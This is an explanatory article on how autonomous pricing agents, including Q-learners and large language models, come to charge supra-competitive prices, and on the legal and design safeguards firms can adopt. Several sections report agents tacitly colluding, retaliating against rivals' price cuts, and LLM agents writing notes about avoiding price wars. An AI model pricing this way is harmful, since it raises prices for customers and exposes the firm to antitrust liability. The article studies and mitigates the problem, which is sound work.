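# Safeguards firms can build into autonomous pricing agents to keep prices competitive

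## How pricing agents come to charge more than the competitive price

A pricing agent is software that sets a firm's prices without a human approving each one. Airlines and hotels have used revenue-management programs for decades, and automated pricing spread to small sellers through online marketplaces. Chen, Mislove and Wilson tracked more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in 2015 and found that over a third of the vendors had already automated their pricing. Unlike the older programs, recent agents learn. Some try different prices and keep those that earn the most. Others give the sales history to a large language model and ask it for a price.

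Economists and competition authorities worry that two pricing agents can settle on supra-competitive prices, meaning prices above the level that competing firms would reach. This can happen even though each agent works only for its own firm, nobody asked for higher prices, and the agents exchange no messages. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high by responding to each other without an agreement. Competition law can do little about it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) summarizes more than a century of American practice as a ban on backroom deals, and two agents that arrive at a high price by trial and error have made no deal.

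### The standard duopoly

Most experiments on the subject use one simulated market, the standard duopoly. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set it up with two firms whose products are similar but not identical. In every period both firms post a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. The share of customers who buy from firm *i* follows a logit formula:

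$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a$ the quality of the products and $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the two products seem to customers, so that with a small $\mu$ a slightly lower price draws many of them over. The usual values are $a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$ and $\mu = 0.25$. Each unit costs $c = 1$, which gives the firm a profit of $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$ per period. (Notation varies: Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, write $\mu$ for the inverse, so the same market has $\mu = 4$ in their formulas.)

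The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can raise its current profit by changing its own price alone. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives it step by step. Suppose firm *i* raises its price a little. It earns slightly more on each of its $q_i$ sales, but it loses customers at the rate $q_i(1-q_i)/\mu$, and each of them was worth $p_i - c$. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel:

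$$p_i = c + \frac{\mu}{1-q_i}$$

Because $q_i$ depends on the price, the equation needs a numerical solution, which is 1.473 when both firms charge the same price. This is still well above cost because customers who prefer one product will pay extra for it.

The monopoly price, at the other end of the range, maximises the firms' joint profit. A single owner of both products would care only about losing customers who leave the market altogether. The rate of loss is then $q(1-2q)/\mu$, and the condition becomes $p = c + \mu/(1-2q)$, which gives a price of 1.925.

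Substituting these prices into the demand formula gives the profits below, for a market of size 1. Some papers multiply quantities by 100, so their two benchmark profits are 22.29 and 33.75.

| Prices | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 | Customers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 6% |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.338 | 0.338 | 27% |
| Firm 1 cuts to 1.66, firm 2 stays at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.201 | 16% |
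| Both charge 2.35 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 67% |

If two firms both charge 1.925, each earns 0.338 per period. Either could cut its price to 1.66 and earn 0.412 in that period at the other's expense. If firms looked only at the current period, one would cut, the other would follow, and prices would fall to 1.473.

The prospect of losing future profit could stop the slide. If the rival responded to the cut by charging the Nash price from then on, the firm that cut would gain 0.074 once and lose 0.115 in every later period. A firm that values next period's profit at more than about 40 percent of today's would then do better not to cut its price. Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, and the agents in their main experiments use a weight of 95 percent.

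### The collusion index

To compare experiments, researchers place each outcome on a scale with the Nash benchmark at 0 and the monopoly benchmark at 1. Calvano and colleagues build this collusion index from profits, Garra from prices:

$$\Delta_{\text{profit}} = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{price}} = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

The bar marks the average over the periods under study, *N* the Nash benchmark and *M* the monopoly benchmark.

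The two versions can give quite different values for the same prices, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If two firms both charge the price halfway between the benchmarks, their price index is 0.5 and their profit index is 0.71. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) reran the 2020 experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and found a price index of 0.67, while the original paper reports a profit index of 0.85. Despite the apparent conflict, the two results are nearly the same, since a common price a little under 1.78 gives both figures.

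Above the monopoly price, the profit and price indices diverge sharply. Further price increases drive customers away faster than they raise margins, so profits fall. At a common price of 2.35, each firm is back to its Nash profit of 0.223, as the last row of the table shows. The profit index is then about 0, so an auditor who looked only at profits would judge the market competitive, even though the price index is 1.94 and two thirds of customers buy nothing.

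### Q-learning and the experiments of 2020

The agents in the 2020 experiments used Q-learning, a method that uses trial and error to estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation. Each agent kept a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have posted in the previous period and a column for every price the agent could charge now. With 15 permitted prices, the table had 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 cells. Each cell held the agent's current estimate of the total present and discounted future profit from charging that price after that pair of prices.

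Every period runs as follows:

1. The agent finds the row for last period's prices.
2. Usually it charges the price with the highest value in that row. With a certain probability it charges a random price instead, which is how it explores.
3. It observes its profit $\pi$ and the rival's price, which together with its own determines the next row.
4. It revises the one cell it has just used: the new value is $(1-\alpha)$ times the old value plus $\alpha$ times $[\pi + \delta \max Q']$.

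In the last step, $\alpha$ is the learning rate (0.15 in the main experiment), $\delta$ is the weight on the next period (0.95), and $\max Q'$ is the highest value in the next period's row. The probability that the agent picks a random price falls steadily towards zero, so it explores a lot at first and hardly at all later.

Later arguments about this procedure rely on two of its features. First, the term $\delta \max Q'$ includes future profits in the value of today's price, so the agent values a price cut less if it tends to lead to a row where profits are poor. Second, the agent updates only one cell at a time, so its estimate for a price it seldom charges can stay wrong for a long time.

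Calvano and colleagues let pairs of these agents play until neither agent's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting of the learning parameters. With mid-range settings, a pair needed 850,000 periods on average to reach that point. Final profits were far above the Nash level. The profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the settings, and 0.85 in the setting they studied most closely. Prices nearly always exceeded the Nash price and seldom reached the monopoly price. Adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it. The profit index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

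The agents competed when they had no reason not to. With a weight of only 0.35 on the next period, the profit index fell to 0.16, and agents with no memory of past prices also scored near the bottom of the index. The 0.16 somewhat overstates the departure from competition, because the exact Nash price was not among the 15 permitted prices and the nearest one above it gives an index of 0.12.

High prices alone do not show what keeps them high, so Calvano and colleagues also tested how agents respond to a price cut. Once a pair of agents had settled, they took control of one for a single period and made it charge the price that would earn it the most in that period. The other agent kept using its learned strategy, and both agents did so from the next period on. On average, the rival responded with a cut of its own. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped by about 13 percent,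 to roughly 1.54. Both agents' prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money over time in more than 95 percent of cases, typically 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit. After a small forced cut, both agents went even lower in the following period, which the researchers find hard to reconcile with prices simply drifting back to their earlier level. They interpret the whole pattern as retaliation, in which an agent answers a rival's price cut with its own and so makes cutting unprofitable.

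The practical objection to these experiments is that the learning takes too long. Even if a period lasted only a few minutes, hundreds of thousands of them would take years, and a firm would lose money on random prices for much of that time. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) adds, citing work by den Boer and colleagues, that simpler pricing methods outperform Q-learning. Field data still point to a real effect, since margins at German petrol stations rose after pricing software spread. But Q-learning is best treated as a laboratory model, useful because researchers can inspect every cell of its table.

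### Language models reach high prices without training

A language model needs no training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both firms in the standard duopoly. In each period the model receives an instruction to maximise long-run profit and a warning against pricing above a certain ceiling. It also receives the unit cost, the last 100 periods of prices and of its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote one period earlier. It then writes down its reasoning, updates its notes and sets a price. Nothing in the prompt reveals the demand formula or that the rival is also software, and nothing suggests matching or punishing anyone.

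The economists did 21 runs of 300 periods each with each of two instruction texts, measuring prices over the last 50 periods. Prices ended above the Nash level under both texts. One text brought profits close to the monopoly level, with some prices above the monopoly price. Under the milder text, prices still averaged 1.69. The result held when demand shifted randomly, when products differed in quality, and when agents given different texts competed against each other.

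The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, repeats the higher-priced condition with GPT-5.2. The mean price was 1.79 and the mean profit was 27.19, compared with a Nash profit of 22.29. These give a price index of about 0.70 but a profit index of only 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 throughout, the demand formula would give a profit of 32.5 and an index of 0.89, so the runs must have differed considerably. Some probably went well past the monopoly price and lost customers. The median price of 1.72 and median profit of 29.19 are consistent with this.

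The strength of this tendency depends on the model. Fish and colleagues report it to varying degrees in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series. Garra repeated the original design with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found less of it. Under the wording that led to higher prices, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent passed the monopoly price. Under the milder wording, the average price fell below Nash. A firm therefore cannot predict how one model will price from another model's record. Nor can it rely on agents learning slowly, since the 300 periods in the language-model experiments would take less than a year with daily pricing.

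### Two explanations for the missing price cut

When agents all charge the same high price, any one of them could immediately raise its profit by cutting its price, yet they do not. Calvano and colleagues give two possible explanations: either the agents have learned that a rival's response would wipe out the gain, or they are missing an opportunity. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) records the labels now used for these cases. Collusion is "genuine" when reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and "spurious" when the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

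The evidence that retaliation keeps prices high starts with the forced-cut test and the finding that high prices collapse among agents that are short-sighted or have no memory. Such agents cannot weigh a later price war against an immediate gain, and they price almost competitively. Calvano and colleagues also found that profits were higher in settings where the rival responded more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. Nisan and Zerah explain the mechanism through the Q-learning update, which can teach each agent that a cut leads to a situation prone to price competition, where profits stay low. The agent therefore forgoes the immediate gain.

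*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) provides more recent support, reporting reward and punishment in every run retained for analysis. The selection of runs weakens this evidence a little, because the analysis keeps only runs in which the agents had reached equilibrium play and leaves out others in which the rival responded to a price cut too weakly to deter it.

Fish and colleagues found that some pricing agents built on language models wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars. When the economists added such sentences to an agent's notes, the agent's next price rose. The agents also tended to raise or lower their prices when a rival did.

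One argument that high prices can come from failed learning is that some agents charge them even though they cannot retaliate. Waltman and Kaymak showed this in 2008 with Q-learners that chose quantities instead of prices. Agents with no memory and no concern for the future held back output even more than far-sighted ones did, and Calvano and colleagues themselves doubt that this should be called collusion.

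Several mechanisms could lead pricing agents to charge more than the competitive price. Abada and Lambin attribute high prices to imperfect exploration, in which the agents stop experimenting before they discover what a price cut would earn. Banchio and Mantegazza describe "spontaneous coupling", in which the value estimates of two agents that learn side by side become correlated, keeping both agents' prices high without any threat of retaliation. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) notes that Banchio and Mantegazza also proved that this collusion disappears if the agents update the value of every price in each period, not just the price they charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite a matching result by Asker and colleagues for short-sighted agents.

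Failed learning can also raise prices without Q-learning. Many firms estimate a demand curve from past sales and then charge the price that looks most profitable. If the estimate ignores the rival's price and both firms' prices happen to move together, each firm sees its sales hold up well when it raises its price, concludes that customers are not very price-sensitive, and raises it again. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* studies firms that first post independent random prices, then repeatedly estimate demand with a faulty model and optimise their prices against it. It proves that when the early prices are close enough together, every firm ends up charging more than the competitive price, even though no firm punishes another.

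Pricing agents may also come to charge more by adapting to one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched agents that had settled with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level. Eschenbaum and colleagues made the same swap with learning switched off, and prices fell back to the Nash level on average. If the agents had learned a general rule for punishing price cuts, they should have kept more of their advantage.

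The forced-cut test doesn't settle the matter either. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes an experiment in which one of two Q-learners was forced to charge more for a period and then dropped its price below the earlier level. A firm that raises its price helps its rival, so a price war afterwards is an odd punishment, although a strategy could in principle respond to any departure from the usual price, including an increase. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from tests in 2026 that the agents never try the price cuts that would be profitable.

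Both mechanisms probably operate, in different agents and perhaps within a single one, and a firm that misjudges which is raising its prices can make the problem worse. If agents charge too much because they stopped exploring too early, more exploration should bring prices down. Yet in the 2020 experiments, profits tended to be highest when agents explored extensively, up to a point, as one would expect if they were learning to retaliate. A firm that checks only for retaliation, however, would clear the estimate-and-optimise programs, which don't retaliate. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) notes the same division in proposals for audits. Harrington would test an algorithm for reward and punishment, while Hartline and colleagues would measure its calibrated regret, roughly the extra profit it would have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with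 another.

### Where a firm can act

A firm that earns more at high prices may see little reason to stop its agent from charging them, but legal risk gives it one. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The firm controls only its own agent, not its rival's, but it can still act at seven points, from the agent's design to its conduct in the market.

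- Data: the firm decides whether the agent sees rivals' prices, how far back its memory goes, and whose data its supplier feeds into it. An agent that cannot observe a rival's cut cannot answer it directly.
- Objective: the weight on future profit and the choice of learning algorithm determine whether the agent can trade a gain today against a price war tomorrow, and how thoroughly it learns what a lower price would earn.
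- Reward: the firm can subtract a penalty from the profit signal when the agent retaliates or prices too high.
- Instructions: with a language model, the wording of the task moves prices, and the model's stated reasoning gives the firm something to read.
- Tests: before release, the firm can force price cuts and rises, swap the agent's partners, and calculate whether a smarter seller would have undercut.
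- Audits: once the agent is live, its record of prices and sales allows a check on whether it keeps passing up profitable cuts.
- Intervention: somebody must have the authority to override, retrain or switch off the agent when an alarm sounds, and must know beforehand what price the firm will charge in the meantime.

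## What the law requires, and limits on the agent's data and supplier

A firm usually breaks no competition law if it builds its own pricing agent, gives the agent the firm's sales records and rivals' posted prices, and ends up charging more than the Nash price. The legal risk comes mainly from rivals' confidential data and from suppliers that price for several competitors. A firm can remove much of that risk by controlling what information reaches its agent. That alone will not make its prices competitive, because the agents in Calvano and colleagues' experiments reached high prices without any confidential data.

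### The agreement requirement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US statute against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read these words as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (29 July 2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, explains how a plaintiff can show an agreement without direct proof. Similar prices are not enough, since each firm may have set them independently. The plaintiff also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy.

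In a market with few sellers, motive and seemingly irrational conduct are weak evidence of an agreement. Each seller can see that rivals would match a price cut, so it may hold its price without talking to them. The Third Circuit accepts that firms can keep prices above competitive levels this way without acting in concert. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is lawful under Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

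European Union law covers slightly more conduct. Article 101 of the EU treaty applies to "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition. However, the EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1970s that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its rivals do. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold together, and it requires no agreement. An authority must prove both dominance and abuse, which is hard when the only complaint is a high price.

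The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction. A firm therefore cannot escape liability by blaming its software. But this comparison determines only who is liable for an infringement. If two agents do only what two human pricing managers could lawfully do, their firms have not committed one.

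### Two rulings on the same hotel software

Two American appeals courts have ruled on GuestRev, a program that recommends hotel room rates. Its supplier, Cendyn, serves competing hotels. The hotels won one case and lost the other, although the plaintiffs in both cited Cendyn's statement that clients accept its recommendations 90 percent of the time.

Las Vegas Strip hotels won in the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). On appeal, hotel guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow Cendyn's software, but still argued that the hotels' separate licences had together raised prices. The judges answered that licensing the software does not stop a hotel from undercutting its neighbours or make undercutting less attractive. They compared Cendyn to a research firm that sells several hotels the same study of what guests want. The Supreme Court declined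 to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

Unlike the Las Vegas plaintiffs, the Atlantic City plaintiffs in *Cornish-Adebiyi* alleged that each casino-hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current prices and occupancy, that the program analysed these together with the same confidential data from competitors, and that every hotel received new rates several times a day. They also alleged that each hotel knew the others were doing this.

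Several other allegations persuaded the Third Circuit to reinstate the case. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8 percent while their room revenue rose by about 22 percent. Casino hotels have an added reason to fill rooms, because guests gamble, so one would expect at least some hotels to cut rates. A Cendyn executive had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them.

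The ruling decides only whether the allegations are plausible enough for the case to proceed. The judges made no finding about how the software works, and the plaintiffs will need more evidence later. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) treats the decision as a break with the Ninth Circuit, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think it could lead to Supreme Court review. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, instead sees an emerging consensus in which claims tend to survive if plaintiffs allege that the supplier pooled confidential data and fail if they do not. The opinions fit that reading better, since the Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with others.

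Even so, the distinction is less clear than it looks. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes the Las Vegas software, too, as drawing on the hotels' confidential information. The judges had read the complaint as alleging only that each hotel's data shaped its own recommendations. A case can therefore depend on where data travels inside a supplier's system, which many client firms would not know.

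A firm's position can also change after it signs with a supplier. The Atlantic City hotels adopted the software over fourteen years, and they argued that this proved they had not acted together. The Third Circuit was unconvinced, partly because learning software can start to support collusion later, once more competitors feed it their data. A supplier check from 2020 is therefore little evidence about a product that has since gained clients and retrained its models.

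### The RealPage settlement

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department sued it in 2024 for using landlords' confidential data to align their prices. A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The detailed terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) are the closest American law comes to a technical specification for a shared pricing tool.

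The restrictions on RealPage treat the live operation of its software separately from the training of its models. When the software generates a rent, it may not use confidential data of any age from other owners' buildings, with a narrow exception for buildings with little history. For training, RealPage may use such data if it is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. The models may not capture geographic effects below the state level, which prevents them from learning how landlords in one city set rents. RealPage may use data on other owners' rents to train only one model, the one that predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving an offer.

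RealPage may still let a landlord accept rents automatically if the landlord sets its own limits, including the largest permitted increase or decrease. Any cap on daily changes must be symmetrical, so the software cannot raise rents faster than it lowers them. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting a recommendation or make it harder to reject one. An independent monitor has access to the code and to documents on how the models are trained. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. RealPage's own compliance officer must also audit the product features regularly.

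People disagree about how much the judgment changes. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords that they can carry on mostly as before. The judgment decides no question of law, binds RealPage but not its competitors, and allows the department to reopen the case within five years if the terms prove inadequate. A lawyer for RealPage, which denies wrongdoing, therefore overstated the protection by saying that the department had blessed the legality of RealPage's product changes. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is also resisting RealPage's argument that the federal deal resolves their claims.

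Firms that only use such software also face claims. Greystar, a large landlord, agreed to stop using pricing tools that rely on competitors' non-public data and to stay away from meetings that RealPage hosts for its clients, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*. Renters brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The suits ended in October 2026, when a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

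### California's statute on common pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It goes beyond the federal cases because the data need not be confidential, so a tool that only reads public prices can qualify. An agent that one firm builds and only that firm uses does not qualify. It is less clear whether a general-purpose language model qualifies when two rivals each give it the other's posted prices.

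California's AB 325 prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. Using such an algorithm is not otherwise an offence under the statute. AB 325 also makes it easier to bring a case under California's antitrust law, because a complaint need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases will probably reach the stage where a firm has to hand over its records.

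### What the agent should and should not see

A firm can turn these rules into a short list of permitted inputs.

| Data | Rule | Main cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own sales, costs and stock | Use freely | None |
| General demand signals, such as weather or local events | Use freely | None |
| Rivals' current confidential prices, sales or software settings | Bar from live pricing and from training | Slower detection of shifts in demand |
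| Rivals' older confidential data | Avoid; if a supplier insists, allow only for training, at least a year old and without local detail | Weaker forecasts for new products |
| Rivals' public prices | Use to estimate demand, but limit how quickly the agent can react to them | Late responses to rivals' changes |

Data that a firm buys by subscription may still count as public. In proposed terms for Willow Bridge, another landlord in the RealPage case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) specifies that a paywall does not by itself make information non-public. The test is whether the public can readily get the same information elsewhere. A paid feed of advertised prices is therefore more likely to count as public than a paid feed of the prices customers actually paid after private discounts.

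The standard duopoly gives a rough idea of what these limits cost. Near its best price, a firm gains almost nothing from fine-tuning, so the loss grows with the square of the pricing error $\Delta p$:

$$\frac{\text{lost profit}}{\text{profit}} \approx \frac{(\Delta p)^2}{2\mu(p-c)}$$

With $\mu = 0.25$ and a Nash margin of 0.473, a pricing error of 0.05 lowers profit by about 1 percent, and an error of 0.10 lowers it by about 4 percent. If a rival raises its price from 1.473 to 1.60 and the agent, unable to see this, stays at 1.473, the agent loses a little over 1 percent of the profit it could have made at its new best price of about 1.53.

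The same formula applies to pooled data. If ten similar sellers combine independent sales records, the typical random error in their demand estimate falls to about a third of what one seller would face alone, and the average loss from that error falls to a tenth. For a firm whose own records leave it 0.05 away from the best price, pooling would save about 0.9 percent of profit. That saving matters in a business with thin margins, but it is small next to the cost of an antitrust suit. A firm could lose much more on a new product with no sales history. The RealPage terms address this problem. If an owner has no comparable building of its own, the software may use another owner's data from outside the metropolitan area until the building has two years of records.

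A firm can hide rivals' public prices from its agent to guard against retaliation, but an agent that ignores rivals when it estimates demand can underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* studies this error. A safer design uses rivals' past prices to estimate demand but keeps their latest prices out of the step that chooses today's price.

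A short delay in seeing rivals' prices probably achieves little. The firm that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 would gain 0.074 per period until its rival responds, then lose 0.115 per period. If the firm values profit in the next period at 95 percent of profit now, the cut is profitable only if the response takes at least 19 periods. Firms that set prices daily are much more patient than that, so the delay would have to be even longer. Learning agents may find it harder to connect a delayed punishment with the cut that caused it, which would help, but the calculation gives no reason to rely on hiding yesterday's prices.

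A firm should be more cautious about restricting an agent's data on demand. The economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, whom the Third Circuit cites, found that better demand forecasts make each firm more tempted to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay high prices. Removing data on weather or local events would make the agent less accurate and could make high prices more stable.

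### Keeping clients apart at a supplier

A promise not to "share data" covers less than most buyers would assume. A supplier could keep that promise and still train a single model on two clients' data, so that one firm's recent sales shape its rival's prices. The RealPage terms prohibit disclosing one client's data to another, even if the supplier has aggregated or anonymised it.

To separate clients properly, a supplier would store each client's confidential data separately and train the parts of the model that choose live prices only on that client's data. It would also keep each client's settings private. The RealPage terms treat these settings as competitively sensitive, since a landlord's chosen occupancy target or price limit reveals its strategy. The supplier's advisers need the same separation, because someone who helps two competing shops configure their agents can pass information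 between them even if the software keeps their data apart.

Even a shared assumption can make competitors' prices more alike. When RealPage lacks data for a building, it may use a "synthetic curve", an invented demand curve that contains no confidential information. The terms forbid it from giving the same curve to different owners in one metropolitan area. A buyer of any pricing agent could likewise ask the supplier not to give it the same default settings, starting prices or, for a language model, standard instructions as its competitors. The buyer should lose little by this if it has enough sales to replace the defaults quickly. No court has held that using common defaults is unlawful on its own, and the Ninth Circuit explicitly allows competitors to use the same service.

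Before it signs, a firm can put these questions to a supplier and write the answers into the contract:

- Does any other client's non-public data affect our prices, either during training or when the software runs? How old is it, and how local?
- Do our direct competitors use the same model, defaults or human advisers?
- Who can see our settings, and does the software use them to price for anyone else?
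- Does the supplier record, score or discourage rejected recommendations?
- Will it tell us before it retrains the model, adds a data source or changes the objective?
- Can an independent expert inspect the code and the training records?

The plaintiffs in the Atlantic City case used Cendyn's public statements about acceptance rates and price competition against the hotels that bought its product. A firm that chooses a supplier for its promise to prevent price wars gives a plaintiff part of the motive they need to show.

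Smaller firms may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. They can still refuse to upload confidential data, or choose a tool that runs entirely on their own records. Both options make forecasts somewhat worse, and a firm that uses an in-house agent must also pay to build and test it.

### Freedom to reject a price

The law does not require a person to approve every price, and a rule that did would abolish pricing agents. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels even though it knew that GuestRev had an "autopilot" setting, and the RealPage terms permit automatic acceptance within limits that the client sets.

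A firm needs to be able to reject its pricing agent's decisions, especially when an outside supplier provides the agent. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade if it independently hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. A firm can avoid becoming the test case by keeping the right to change any price at any time without the supplier's permission. To use that right in practice, someone on duty needs the access and authority to change prices. The limits within which the agent acts alone should allow price cuts as readily as increases.

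The right to override gives little protection to firms that have agreed on prices. Both appeals courts note that competitors can fix prices through recommendations that none of them must follow. Rejecting prices just to lower the acceptance rate also has drawbacks, because the firm loses profit if the agent's price was better, and a pattern of pointless changes would look contrived in court. For a firm with a busy online shop, delay is usually the bigger problem, since a manager who holds back an unusual price for an hour may be delaying a useful response to a sudden change in demand. The firm can reduce these delays by widening the bounds within which the agent sets prices without review, but that leaves the manager little to review.

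### Records can help or hurt

A firm that keeps logs can show what its agent saw and why a price changed. The Third Circuit said that a conspiracy claim might well fail if the supposed colluders routinely departed from the recommended prices, and an override log is the natural way to prove those departures. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *Eturas* (2016), where the operator of a shared travel-booking platform had told agencies that it would cap online discounts at 3 percent. An agency that knew of the message was presumed to have joined in, but could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself or reporting the message to the authorities. Evidence that it had consistently given larger discounts could also help.

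The Justice Department's 2024 guidance on antitrust compliance programmes gives firms another reason to keep records. Prosecutors weigh the quality of these programmes when they decide on charges and recommend penalties. If a firm uses AI or revenue-management software, they ask whether it assessed the antitrust risk, whether compliance staff understood the tool and took part in its deployment, and how quickly the firm could detect and correct a bad decision. A firm would struggle to answer without dated test results and a record of what it changed. A good programme may earn leniency, but it doesn't give immunity or prevent private plaintiffs from suing.

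The same files can incriminate a firm. If an internal audit finds that the agent keeps passing up profitable price cuts, and managers leave it running because profits are good, that alone does not show an agreement in a concentrated market. But combined with pooled data or contacts between competitors, it would support the claim that the firm acted against its own interest because it trusted its rivals to do the same. Intent can also matter when there is no agreement. In a 1984 case about DuPont and other makers of petrol additives, a federal appeals court said that the Federal Trade Commission could not condemn such conduct without some sign of oppressiveness, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

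Pricing agents that use language models can leave a new kind of written evidence. Fish and colleagues found agents that wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars, and a plaintiff could present such a note alongside the Cendyn executive's warning about a race to the bottom. The note doesn't prove contact with a rival, but a jury may find it hard to ignore, particularly if a manager read it.

Some firms will choose not to audit their pricing agents, which is probably a mistake. Competitors, customers and regulators can reconstruct a firm's posted prices from outside, so without an audit the firm mostly loses its own explanation for them. Having lawyers direct sensitive reviews may protect their advice from disclosure, but an opponent can still obtain the underlying prices and logs. Above all, a firm needs to avoid having a documented warning with no documented response, so it should decide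 who will act on an audit's findings before it commissions one.

### Liability for the agent's prices

Some scholars think the agreement requirement no longer suits software. In *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019), the law professor Michal Gal argued that courts could treat certain design choices as plus factors, such as making an algorithm easy for competitors to read or locking it so that it cannot easily change course. Joseph Harrington has proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms whose properties support prices above the competitive level, whether or not anyone agreed to use them. Under "compliance by design", a firm would have to build such limits into the agent before releasing it.

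Their case rests on the firms' control of the agents, which only the firms can inspect and change. Customers pay the same overcharge whether managers arranged it or two agents learned it. Software also weakens an old defence of the agreement requirement, because a court can order a firm to alter a program, and experts can run both versions to see whether the order worked. Donald Turner, a law professor who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division, made that defence in 1962, arguing that a court could not sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions when it sets a price.

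It is hard to identify a blameworthy price. The Ninth Circuit stresses that a higher price can be fully consistent with competition, and the standard duopoly shows how easily a court could get this wrong. The Nash price is 1.473 when $\mu$ is 0.25 but 1.613 when it is 0.35, because customers are less willing to switch when they see the products as more different. If the true value were 0.35 and an expert assumed 0.25, two firms charging the Nash price would get a price index of 0.31.

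A firm's price also depends on a rival it does not control. If the rival charges the monopoly price, the firm's most profitable response is to undercut it at about 1.66. Competition law is meant to encourage this undercutting, yet the firm's price index would be about 0.4. If the law punished the price itself, the firm would have to charge less than its most profitable price to make up for its rival's behaviour.

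These examples are an argument against liability for high prices as such. They are a weaker argument against a rule about conduct, under which liability would depend on whether the firm tested its agent, whether it found retaliation or missed price cuts, and what it then did. Such a rule would still need a workable standard of proof, perhaps through certification before release or audits of regret afterwards. Firms could still charge high prices that they reached by competing. American and EU law do not generally impose such a rule today, so a firm that adopts these checks goes beyond the agreement requirement.

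## Choosing the objective and the learning algorithm

A firm also chooses what its agent maximises and how it learns, and these choices can rule out high prices without a penalty in the reward. The Q-learning agents of 2020 weighted future profit heavily and learned only from the prices they charged. Agents that maximise current profit and work out what other prices would have earned behave very differently.

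### Domination-avoiding agents

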